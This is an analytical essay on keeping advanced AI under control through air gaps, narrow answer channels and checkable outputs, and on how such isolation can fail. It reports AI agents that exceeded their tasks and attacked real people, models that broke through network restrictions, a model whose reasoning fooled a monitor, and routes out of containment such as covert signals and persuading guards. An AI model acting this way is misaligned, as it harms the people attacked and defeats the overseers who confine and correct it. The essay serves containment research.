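The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, may only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe. An n-bit answer can be any of 2^n messages, so each added bit doubles the number of possible messages.

| Answer | Bits | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| One of 32 listed designs | 5 | 32 |
| One of 1,024 listed chemicals | 10 | 1,024 |
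| A new design in a 10-kilobyte file | 80,000 | A number more than 24,000 digits long |

People can prepare for both answers to a yes-or-no question before they ask it. If the answer is a 10-kilobyte file, which is about as long as 1,700 words of English, nobody can check every possible file in advance and rule out the dangerous ones, so somebody has to judge the file that arrives.

A narrower channel gives the oracle fewer ways to influence what people do, which makes it safer but less useful. If a council lets it choose only between building a dam and raising the river banks, the worst it can do is pick the wrong one. But it can't suggest moving the road, which may be the best idea. The council can't solve this by listing every option because, as Deutsch pointed out about scientific theories, nobody can list an idea that nobody has had yet.

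The number of bits in an answer is also a poor measure of the stakes. A yes-or-no answer about whether missiles are on their way could do far more harm than a long essay about tomatoes.

People can get more information through a narrow channel by asking several questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one item from more than a million. But those answers also form a 20-bit message, and an oracle that optimized the whole series could give answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore propose rewarding each answer separately and designing the oracle to pursue only the reward for its current answer.

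Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest, but only if they can check the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, the two oracles could each supply half of a harmful message. This method would work for finding a leak in a pipeline with 1,024 segments. One oracle names a stretch of 32 segments, engineers confirm that the stretch is losing pressure, and another oracle names the segment. It wouldn't work for finding the combination to a safe, because people can't check half a combination on its own.

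Even a short answer can be expensive to judge. If an oracle recommends one research project from a list, nobody knows how the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. The sponsor then has to pay for a second project to test the advice.

### Answers that are easy to check

A long answer is much less of a problem if it is hard to find but easy to check. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone told that the answer is 83 and 97 can check it in a minute without having to trust the person who told them.

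Mathematical proofs can work the same way. In November 2026, the news site Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, as its *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* records. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes computer checks that confirmed this version.

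Someone who read one line every five seconds for 40 hours a week would need more than eleven years to read the longer version and less than three weeks to read the shorter one. The computer could check both easily. The check doesn't depend on whether Claude had an internet connection, so a proof from an air-gapped AGI would be just as easy to verify.

A developer could even put the checker on a second isolated computer and let out only the word "accepted" or "rejected". People would then receive a single bit, even if the AGI wrote a proof of 17 million lines. They would know that the theorem was true but not why, which is a loss because mathematicians often value a proof for its methods. To learn the methods, they would have to read the proof, which would again be a very long message from the AGI.

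A checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If someone has defined a term wrongly, the checker may accept a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended, so people still have to read the statement and its definitions. The checker could also have a flaw, which a system good at finding flaws might exploit to get a false proof accepted. Using several independently written checkers makes this harder, because the same file would have to get past all of them. Checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving or whether somebody will misuse it. Checkers also ignore comments, where the AGI could write anything to its readers.

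The same limits apply to software. Engineers might prove that a water plant's control program never adds more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. If they forgot to require a minimum, a program that added none would pass.

Easy checks are less common outside mathematics and some kinds of programming. A school can quickly confirm that a timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, but a new drug may be as hard to test as it was to find, because patients have to take it and doctors have to wait to see its effects. An isolated AGI could still design the drug, but people would have to treat the design as a suggestion.

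### Work that needs live contact

Much of the work people want from AI consists of many small exchanges with the outside world. A shop manager like the one in Anthropic's experiment has to answer customers, ask suppliers about prices and react when a delivery doesn't arrive. If a technician carried the messages across an air gap twice a day, the customers would probably go elsewhere, and the technician's wages would exceed the shop's earnings. An AI that keeps a payment service running has to respond even faster, because a fault can stop thousands of purchases in a minute.

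*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI companies connect their systems because an AI that can read email and use the web makes more money. It calls the old idea of keeping advanced AI in a box "rather quaint". OpenAI moved back towards isolation in October by taking training offline, but its customers still use connected models. They evidently value the connection, though this doesn't show how much they would lose without it.

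How useful an isolated AI is for laboratory work depends on how often it needs results. Suppose it chooses 20 experiments, each based on the one before, and each takes two hours. If it controls the instruments, it finishes in 40 hours, but if somebody brings it the results once per working day, it needs four weeks. The laboratory could avoid the delay by putting the instruments on the AI's side of the gap, with no connection to anything else. But the AI could then make physical things, and staff would have to be careful about what they carried out of the room.

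### Whether isolated tests are realistic

Security tests are a harder case because they are one of the main reasons for isolating a model. *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet?*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports researchers' objection that a strict air gap "réduit le réalisme" (reduces realism). According to its headline, isolation makes the tests safer but less useful.

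The objection is reasonable if testers want to know what a criminal could do with a model, because a criminal can look up a newly discovered flaw, download an attack program or rent a server. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access for this reason in tests it described in August 2026. It switched off the developers' filters against dangerous behaviour and ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

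AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how staff design the tests. After these changes, AISI could resume most of its evaluations. It had lost some weeks of testing, which is a small loss if the new tests are as informative as the old ones, but someone still has to compare the results to find out.

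A test can be unrealistic for reasons unrelated to the internet. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute began by adapting public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden code. These were too simple and had little of the monitoring that real defenders use, so AISI built its own ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software. These ranges can run without an internet connection, and a good one may be more realistic than a simple puzzle with internet access.

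Realism matters for testing a model's behaviour as well as its skill. A model that recognises a fake network may behave better there than it would on a real one. But testers shouldn't solve this by using the real internet, because any bad behaviour they discover there may harm someone.

*Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, passwords and networks. This implies that some tests need such access. The guidance advises testers to give agents as few permissions as possible, use passwords that soon expire, and practise shutting everything down. Tests run this way are more realistic than air-gapped ones, but testers have to get many more details right.

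### What it costs to copy the internet

A tester who wants realistic conditions without using the real internet can build a copy of it. Storing the pages costs little compared with the rest of the work. Ten billion pages of 100 kilobytes each would fill 1,000 terabytes, and at an illustrative $50 per terabyte, the disks would cost $50,000.

A saved copy of a web page can't process an order, reset a password or notice an intruder. Suppose testers want 1,000 working websites, and each takes an engineer five days to build at $1,000 a day. Building them would cost $5 million, and updating them would cost more. AI agents could write much of the code more cheaply, but somebody would still have to check that the copies behaved like the originals. A copy that runs the same software as the real site will have the same undiscovered flaws, but it probably won't include mistakes made by the site's staff,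 such as a password left in a public file.

These costs would come on top of tests that are already expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that accurate tests of models' security skills are becoming too costly as the tests use more computing power. Some testers told Axios they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. A team with only days can't build a simulated internet for each new model, so it needs one ready before the model arrives.

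Testers could save money by sharing a test range. Alspach describes a centre run by World Wide Technology, an American IT company, where customers can test AI hacking tools without exposing live systems. If 20 organisations shared the 1,000 websites, each would pay $250,000. However, developers might train their models on a shared range, and the models would then do better there than elsewhere.

### Which tasks survive isolation

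A rough way to sort tasks is to count how often the AI has to hear back from the outside world:

total time = working time + number of exchanges × delay per exchange

If an AI needs three hours to do a job and a courier carries data across the air gap once a day, a job with one exchange is ready the next day, but a job with 30 exchanges takes a month.

| Task | Contact with the outside | With an air gap |
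|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | One question in, one file out | Survives |
| Write a program to a complete specification | One specification in, one file out | Survives |
| Look for tumours in stored scans | One batch in, one list out | Survives |
| Suggest drugs for a laboratory to test | One exchange per round of tests | Survives with delay |
| Summarise new research | A regular delivery of papers | Survives with delay |
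| Help repair an old machine | A few questions and answers | Survives with delay |
| Serve customers | An exchange every minute or so | Does not survive |
| Buy and sell shares as prices change | Continuous | Does not survive |
| Test attacks on live websites | Continuous | Does not survive |

People can move some tasks up the table by planning ahead. An AI that has to request one paper at a time may wait weeks, but it could start immediately if somebody brought in the whole library. A one-way link into the building would keep the library up to date, so only the AI's answers would be delayed.

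The location of the gap also matters. A bank could run an AI inside a closed network, where it could stop an intruder within a second without reaching the internet. But anyone who could reach the AI could still reach the bank's computers, so the gap protects the rest of the world from the AI without protecting the bank.

People could isolate the most capable system and still use AI for everything at the bottom of the table. A company could keep its AGI offline to work on theorems and drugs while a weaker, better understood model served its customers. People would lose only the extra value of using the AGI for those other tasks. That loss may be close to nothing for a customer who wants to return a kettle, but it could be large for a company competing with a rival whose connected AGI runs everything.

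### Measuring the loss

The value lost to isolation depends on what people use AI for. Suppose 60% of a company's benefit from AI comes from tasks an isolated system can do just as well, 25% from tasks that lose a fifth of their value through delay, and 15% from tasks that become impossible. With an air gap, the company would keep 80% of the benefit. If the shares were 20%, 30% and 50%, it would keep only 44%.

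To replace these invented shares with real ones, researchers could collect a few thousand tasks that people recently gave to AI agents and randomly assign each to one of three arrangements: a normal connection, a one-way supply of data with people carrying the answers out, or a full air gap with one exchange a day. They would record how many tasks the agents finished, how long each took and how many hours people spent carrying and checking data. They would also ask the people who needed the work what a late answer was worth. If connected agents finished 46% of the tasks, as OpenAI's did, researchers would need about 1,060 tasks in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%.

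Another useful measurement would be how many months isolation sets a model back. If an isolated new model is as useful as a connected one from six months earlier, a developer could think of the air gap as a six-month delay. That delay might matter little to a hospital but a great deal to a company with a three-week lead.

For security tests, researchers could make isolated copies of the networks of organisations that agreed to take part, then have the same models attack both the copies and the originals while the owners watched. If a model broke into 70% of the copies and 72% of the originals, testers would lose little by staying offline. If it broke into 70% of the copies but only 30% of the originals, the isolated tests would be overstating the danger. They would be understating it if the model broke into far more originals than copies.

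## Whether an air gap would hold

Isolating an AI makes it less useful, with no benefit in return if the isolation fails. An air gap can fail because the system was never fully disconnected, because people carry something across the gap that they shouldn't, or because the AI persuades them to do so. Even an air gap that works perfectly can make little difference if somebody else runs a similar system without one. Each of these possibilities needs its own evidence, because checking for forgotten cables doesn't show whether the AI could persuade a guard.

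### Whether the gap exists

In the tests that led to the four break-ins by Claude models, every prompt described the environment as offline. It was accidentally connected, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic also had trouble finding where its air gaps were missing. It first searched about 141,000 records of runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting records for METR to examine, it came across a set of records that the search had missed, including an incident from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the intended isolation had been in place. If so, the incidents are a reason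 to distrust claims that a system is air-gapped, but they don't show that a real air gap would fail.

Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018), in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, warned that containment measures built separately may leave places that none of them controls. They reviewed earlier work and ran no experiments, but their warning fits a test in which one company supplied the prompt and another supplied the environment. The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments* also cautions testers against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

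Some of the agents that attacked real targets in 2026 had no barrier to cross. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's own misconfigurations from the case at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), where testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

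| Tests | Isolation that people intended | What the agents had |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | No internet access | Internet access, by mistake |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Restricted network access | A way around the restrictions |
| AISI's 122 runs | None | Internet access, as planned |

None of these agents crossed a strict air gap. A wrong setting can open a connection only if the equipment for it is present, which is a good reason to remove that equipment.

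At least one mistake also becomes more likely as a company runs more tests. If one environment in 500 had an unintended connection, a company using 1,000 environments would have an 86% chance of at least one. That assumes the mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. One partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, so a single misunderstanding may have left several environments connected.

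### Software barriers against a skilled attacker

Even a software barrier set up as intended may contain flaws, and two of OpenAI's models recently proved very good at finding them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the models broke into the hardest simulated network the institute had built.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In its earlier ranges, AISI planted a weak route for models to find, but it left none in this one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months.

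GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. From 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions.

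Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways in which those conditions favoured the models. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies when it releases them to the public. The range had automatic security controls, but no staff to watch for intruders and respond. The actual barrier also differed from the planned one, despite five months of work and an expert review, because a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. It was as if an intruder already had a foothold, though the models still had no login details.

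The range was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways to break in but less to search. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models can probably do more than they did in the test.

Progress was fast in any case. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI says the new results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber capability. A model qualifies if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

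AISI's most important finding for containment is that both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. Suppose a container has three layers of software that fail independently, and each stops a weak model 99 times in 100. The weak model gets through all three once in a million attempts. A stronger model that gets through each of the same layers half the time escapes once in eight attempts.

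AISI kept internet access off throughout the test, so the test measured how well the models could move between connected computers. A model that is twice as good at that isn't necessarily better at reaching a computer with no connection, because a missing cable has no code to exploit. The result therefore weakens the case for sandboxes and firewalls much more than the case for air gaps.

A skilled system might get around physical isolation by sending data through the faint signals computers give off, or by turning on a wireless adapter that engineers disabled in software but didn't remove. But engineers can shield a room and remove an adapter once, while they have to keep finding and fixing flaws in software.

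### What people carry across

Even with a complete physical gap, people usually need to carry something across it. The best-known failure happened at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, made centrifuges there spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens displayed normal readings. The centrifuge controls had no internet connection, so somebody must have brought the worm in, most likely on a USB stick and perhaps without knowing it. Sloan gives the site as Fordo, another Iranian enrichment plant.

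Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges after the Stuxnet attack. Most of them attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither country has officially confirmed it. If they are right, crossing the air gap took a great deal of money, secret knowledge of the plant and at least one unwitting or disloyal carrier. The attackers also had to write the worm's instructions in advance because they couldn't control it remotely once it was inside. The gap made the attack much harder but didn't prevent it. AI could make preparing such an attack cheaper, but somebody would still have to carry the malware inside.

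Stuxnet got into an isolated system from outside, so it is mainly a warning for owners of critical hardware. With an isolated AI, the greater worry is its output, which people carry out deliberately because they built the system to get its answers. If an engineer copies a program the AI wrote to an office computer and runs it, the program can use whatever that computer can reach.

The risk depends heavily on how much data people carry across the gap and what they do with it. A 64-gigabyte USB stick could hold 6.4 million files of 10 kilobytes each, far more than anyone could read. A company could let out only printed pages, which people can read but can't run without typing them in. It could also bring data in over a one-way link, so nobody would need to take a USB stick into the building. These rules are tedious, and staff facing a deadline may be tempted to ignore them.

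### Why no program can check every other program

Staff would have an easier job if a program could reliably separate harmful output from harmless. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no such program can exist. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021, and people sometimes cite it as proof that containment can't work.

They start from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

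1. Suppose somebody has written a checker that can examine any program, along with its data, and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program and add a second part, which does something harmful as soon as the original program stops.
3. The original program does no harm by itself. So the combined program harms people if the original program eventually stops, and harms nobody if it runs forever.
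4. The checker's verdict on the combined program would therefore reveal whether the original program ever stops.
5. Since Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, the checker can't exist.

For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two prime numbers, and open a dam if it found one. To decide whether the program is dangerous, the checker would have to determine whether such a number exists, a question Christian Goldbach raised in 1742. It would also have to answer every other question of this kind, and no general method can answer them all.

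The proof is sound, but it is about a specific kind of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine "containable" if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. That requires a judgement about whether each action would be harmful. A physical barrier that lets nothing through doesn't require that judgement.

Their proof even depends on isolation. In step 3, they assume that the original program can't hurt anyone while it runs, because the machine is cut off from the outside world. They also discuss putting a superintelligence in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They object that complete isolation would sacrifice the superintelligence's enormous benefits, but they don't claim that the cage would fail.

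The theorem also concerns a checker that must reach an answer for every possible program. Engineers can often prove that a particular program is safe, as they already do for some train control systems. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such methods work only for restricted programs, and that a superintelligence acting on information about the whole world would be too complicated. They may well be right, but people could still use a checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless. It would reject many harmless programs because it couldn't prove them so, but it wouldn't have to solve the halting problem.

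A time limit also reduces how much an operator has to predict. Nobody can always predict whether a program will eventually stop, but anyone can find out whether it stops within an hour by running it for an hour. An operator who shuts down an isolated AI every evening doesn't need to know what it would do if left running for months.

The result therefore doesn't rule out a barrier around a single system, but it does apply once people let programs through. They can't expect a filter to block every harmful program and pass every harmless one, so they will have to accept some danger, lose some useful output, or both.

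### Whether an AI could talk its way out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, played the part of an AI to test whether people would keep it confined. In his "AI-box" game, he exchanged typed messages with a gatekeeper who had to keep talking to him for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could win just by refusing to let him out. In 2002 he played two people who were confident that no AI could persuade them, and both released him. He later wrote that he had played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two.

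Nobody outside the games knows how he did it, because the players agreed to keep the conversations secret. Three wins in five games is very little evidence. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, his true success rate could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But they were volunteers who knew they were talking to a man and that nothing terrible would happen if they gave in. The games are a good reply to anyone who is certain that nobody could ever persuade them, but we can't use them to estimate how often a real guard would fail.

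Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments could also understate the danger. He had a few hours with each gatekeeper, while an AGI might work with the same staff for months and earn their trust by being helpful. But his gatekeepers could release him just by saying so. At a properly isolated data centre, a guard persuaded by the AGI would still have to obtain equipment, get it past his colleagues and install it.

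Researchers have since measured how persuasive AI is, though in a different setting. In a study AISI published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing them how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

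That is strong evidence that AI can shift opinions and that developers can make it better at doing so. But changing someone's view of a tax is much easier than getting a trained guard to break a rule when doing so could get him fired. The participants also had no particular reason to resist.

In a more relevant case, a model's reasoning misled an AI guard. Anthropic tested several monitoring systems on the records of its security incidents. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the attack by Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the harm as unreal. This reasoning was mistaken or self-serving, though the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this sort of behaviour.

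An isolated AI may still learn about the people guarding it. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place. An agent that wanted to influence its guards could use this information.

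A company can reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve anything that leaves the isolated system. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of them, and the two outcomes were independent, it would persuade both 1% of the time. If an argument that persuaded one usually persuaded the other, the chance would stay close to 10%. Choosing people with different jobs and bosses would therefore help, as would keeping at least one of them from talking to the AI.

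An AI might not need to trick anyone to get past an air gap. If it produced a string of valuable drugs, its owner could decide that moving data by daily courier was too slow and connect it to the internet, especially if a rival had already connected its own AI.

### Similar systems without a gap

Rivals' decisions affect the risk of an escape even if the first company maintains its air gap. If ten developers run equally capable systems, and each system has an independent 5% chance of a serious escape in a given year, the chance of at least one escape that year is about 40%. If one developer installs a perfect air gap and the other nine do nothing, the chance falls only to 37%. If nine install one, it falls to 5%.

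Open-weight models make it even harder to isolate every capable system. Their developers publish the numerical parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Developers can't recall these copies or see how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards. An air gap at one company doesn't affect copies running elsewhere, and neither does a law that only large developers obey.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, for which AISI had less evidence, it matched a closed model from November 2025.

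OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the same delay holds, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could take longer, because AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made from April onwards. Open models can also be cheap to run. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable.

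An air gap around the most advanced AI systems can give people time to repair vulnerable systems or disconnect critical hardware. They get less time if the developer soon puts the model online. For example, AISI finished testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model, with safeguards, within days.

### How to test a gap

Testers can check whether a gap exists without knowing anything about the AI behind it. Outside inspectors could trace every cable, look for wireless equipment and compare what they found with the plans. Before each run, an automatic check could try to reach a harmless address on the internet and cancel the run if the connection succeeded. Such a check might have caught Anthropic's misconfigurations before a model began work. Inspectors would need to return whenever somebody changed the equipment, because the change could have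 introduced a connection.

AI can help look for openings. In July 2026 AISI described using advanced models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. It has also published SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of software containers. If the strongest available models fail to get out, that is useful evidence about those models but weak evidence about stronger ones. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time it was used.

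An employer could test its door checks by giving some staff harmless marked files to carry and seeing whether the checks caught them. It could also compare the transfer log with the number of devices that actually went in and out. The employer should tell staff that it runs such tests, but not when.

Researchers need a better test of AI persuasion than the AI-box games. They could hire 100 people with experience guarding secure sites and pay them a large bonus for following the rules. Each would work with an AI for several weeks while it tried to persuade them to carry a sealed but harmless file out. Another 100 would work with a skilled human persuader for comparison. The researchers would publish the conversations, with the guards' consent. If none of the first 100 guards gave in, the researchers could be 95% confident that this AI would persuade fewer than 3% of similar guards in those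 conditions.

An AI that knew it was being tested might hold back, so a failed escape is weaker evidence than a successful one. Testers could reduce this problem by rewarding the AI for every weakness it found, but they couldn't be sure it had reported them all.

Inspecting one company's building cannot show what other developers are doing. To find that out, governments would need to inspect other laboratories and keep testing the models that anyone can download. AISI could run each new open-weight model on Zero Energy. Once one of them solved it, no developer's air gap could prevent attackers from getting that level of skill.
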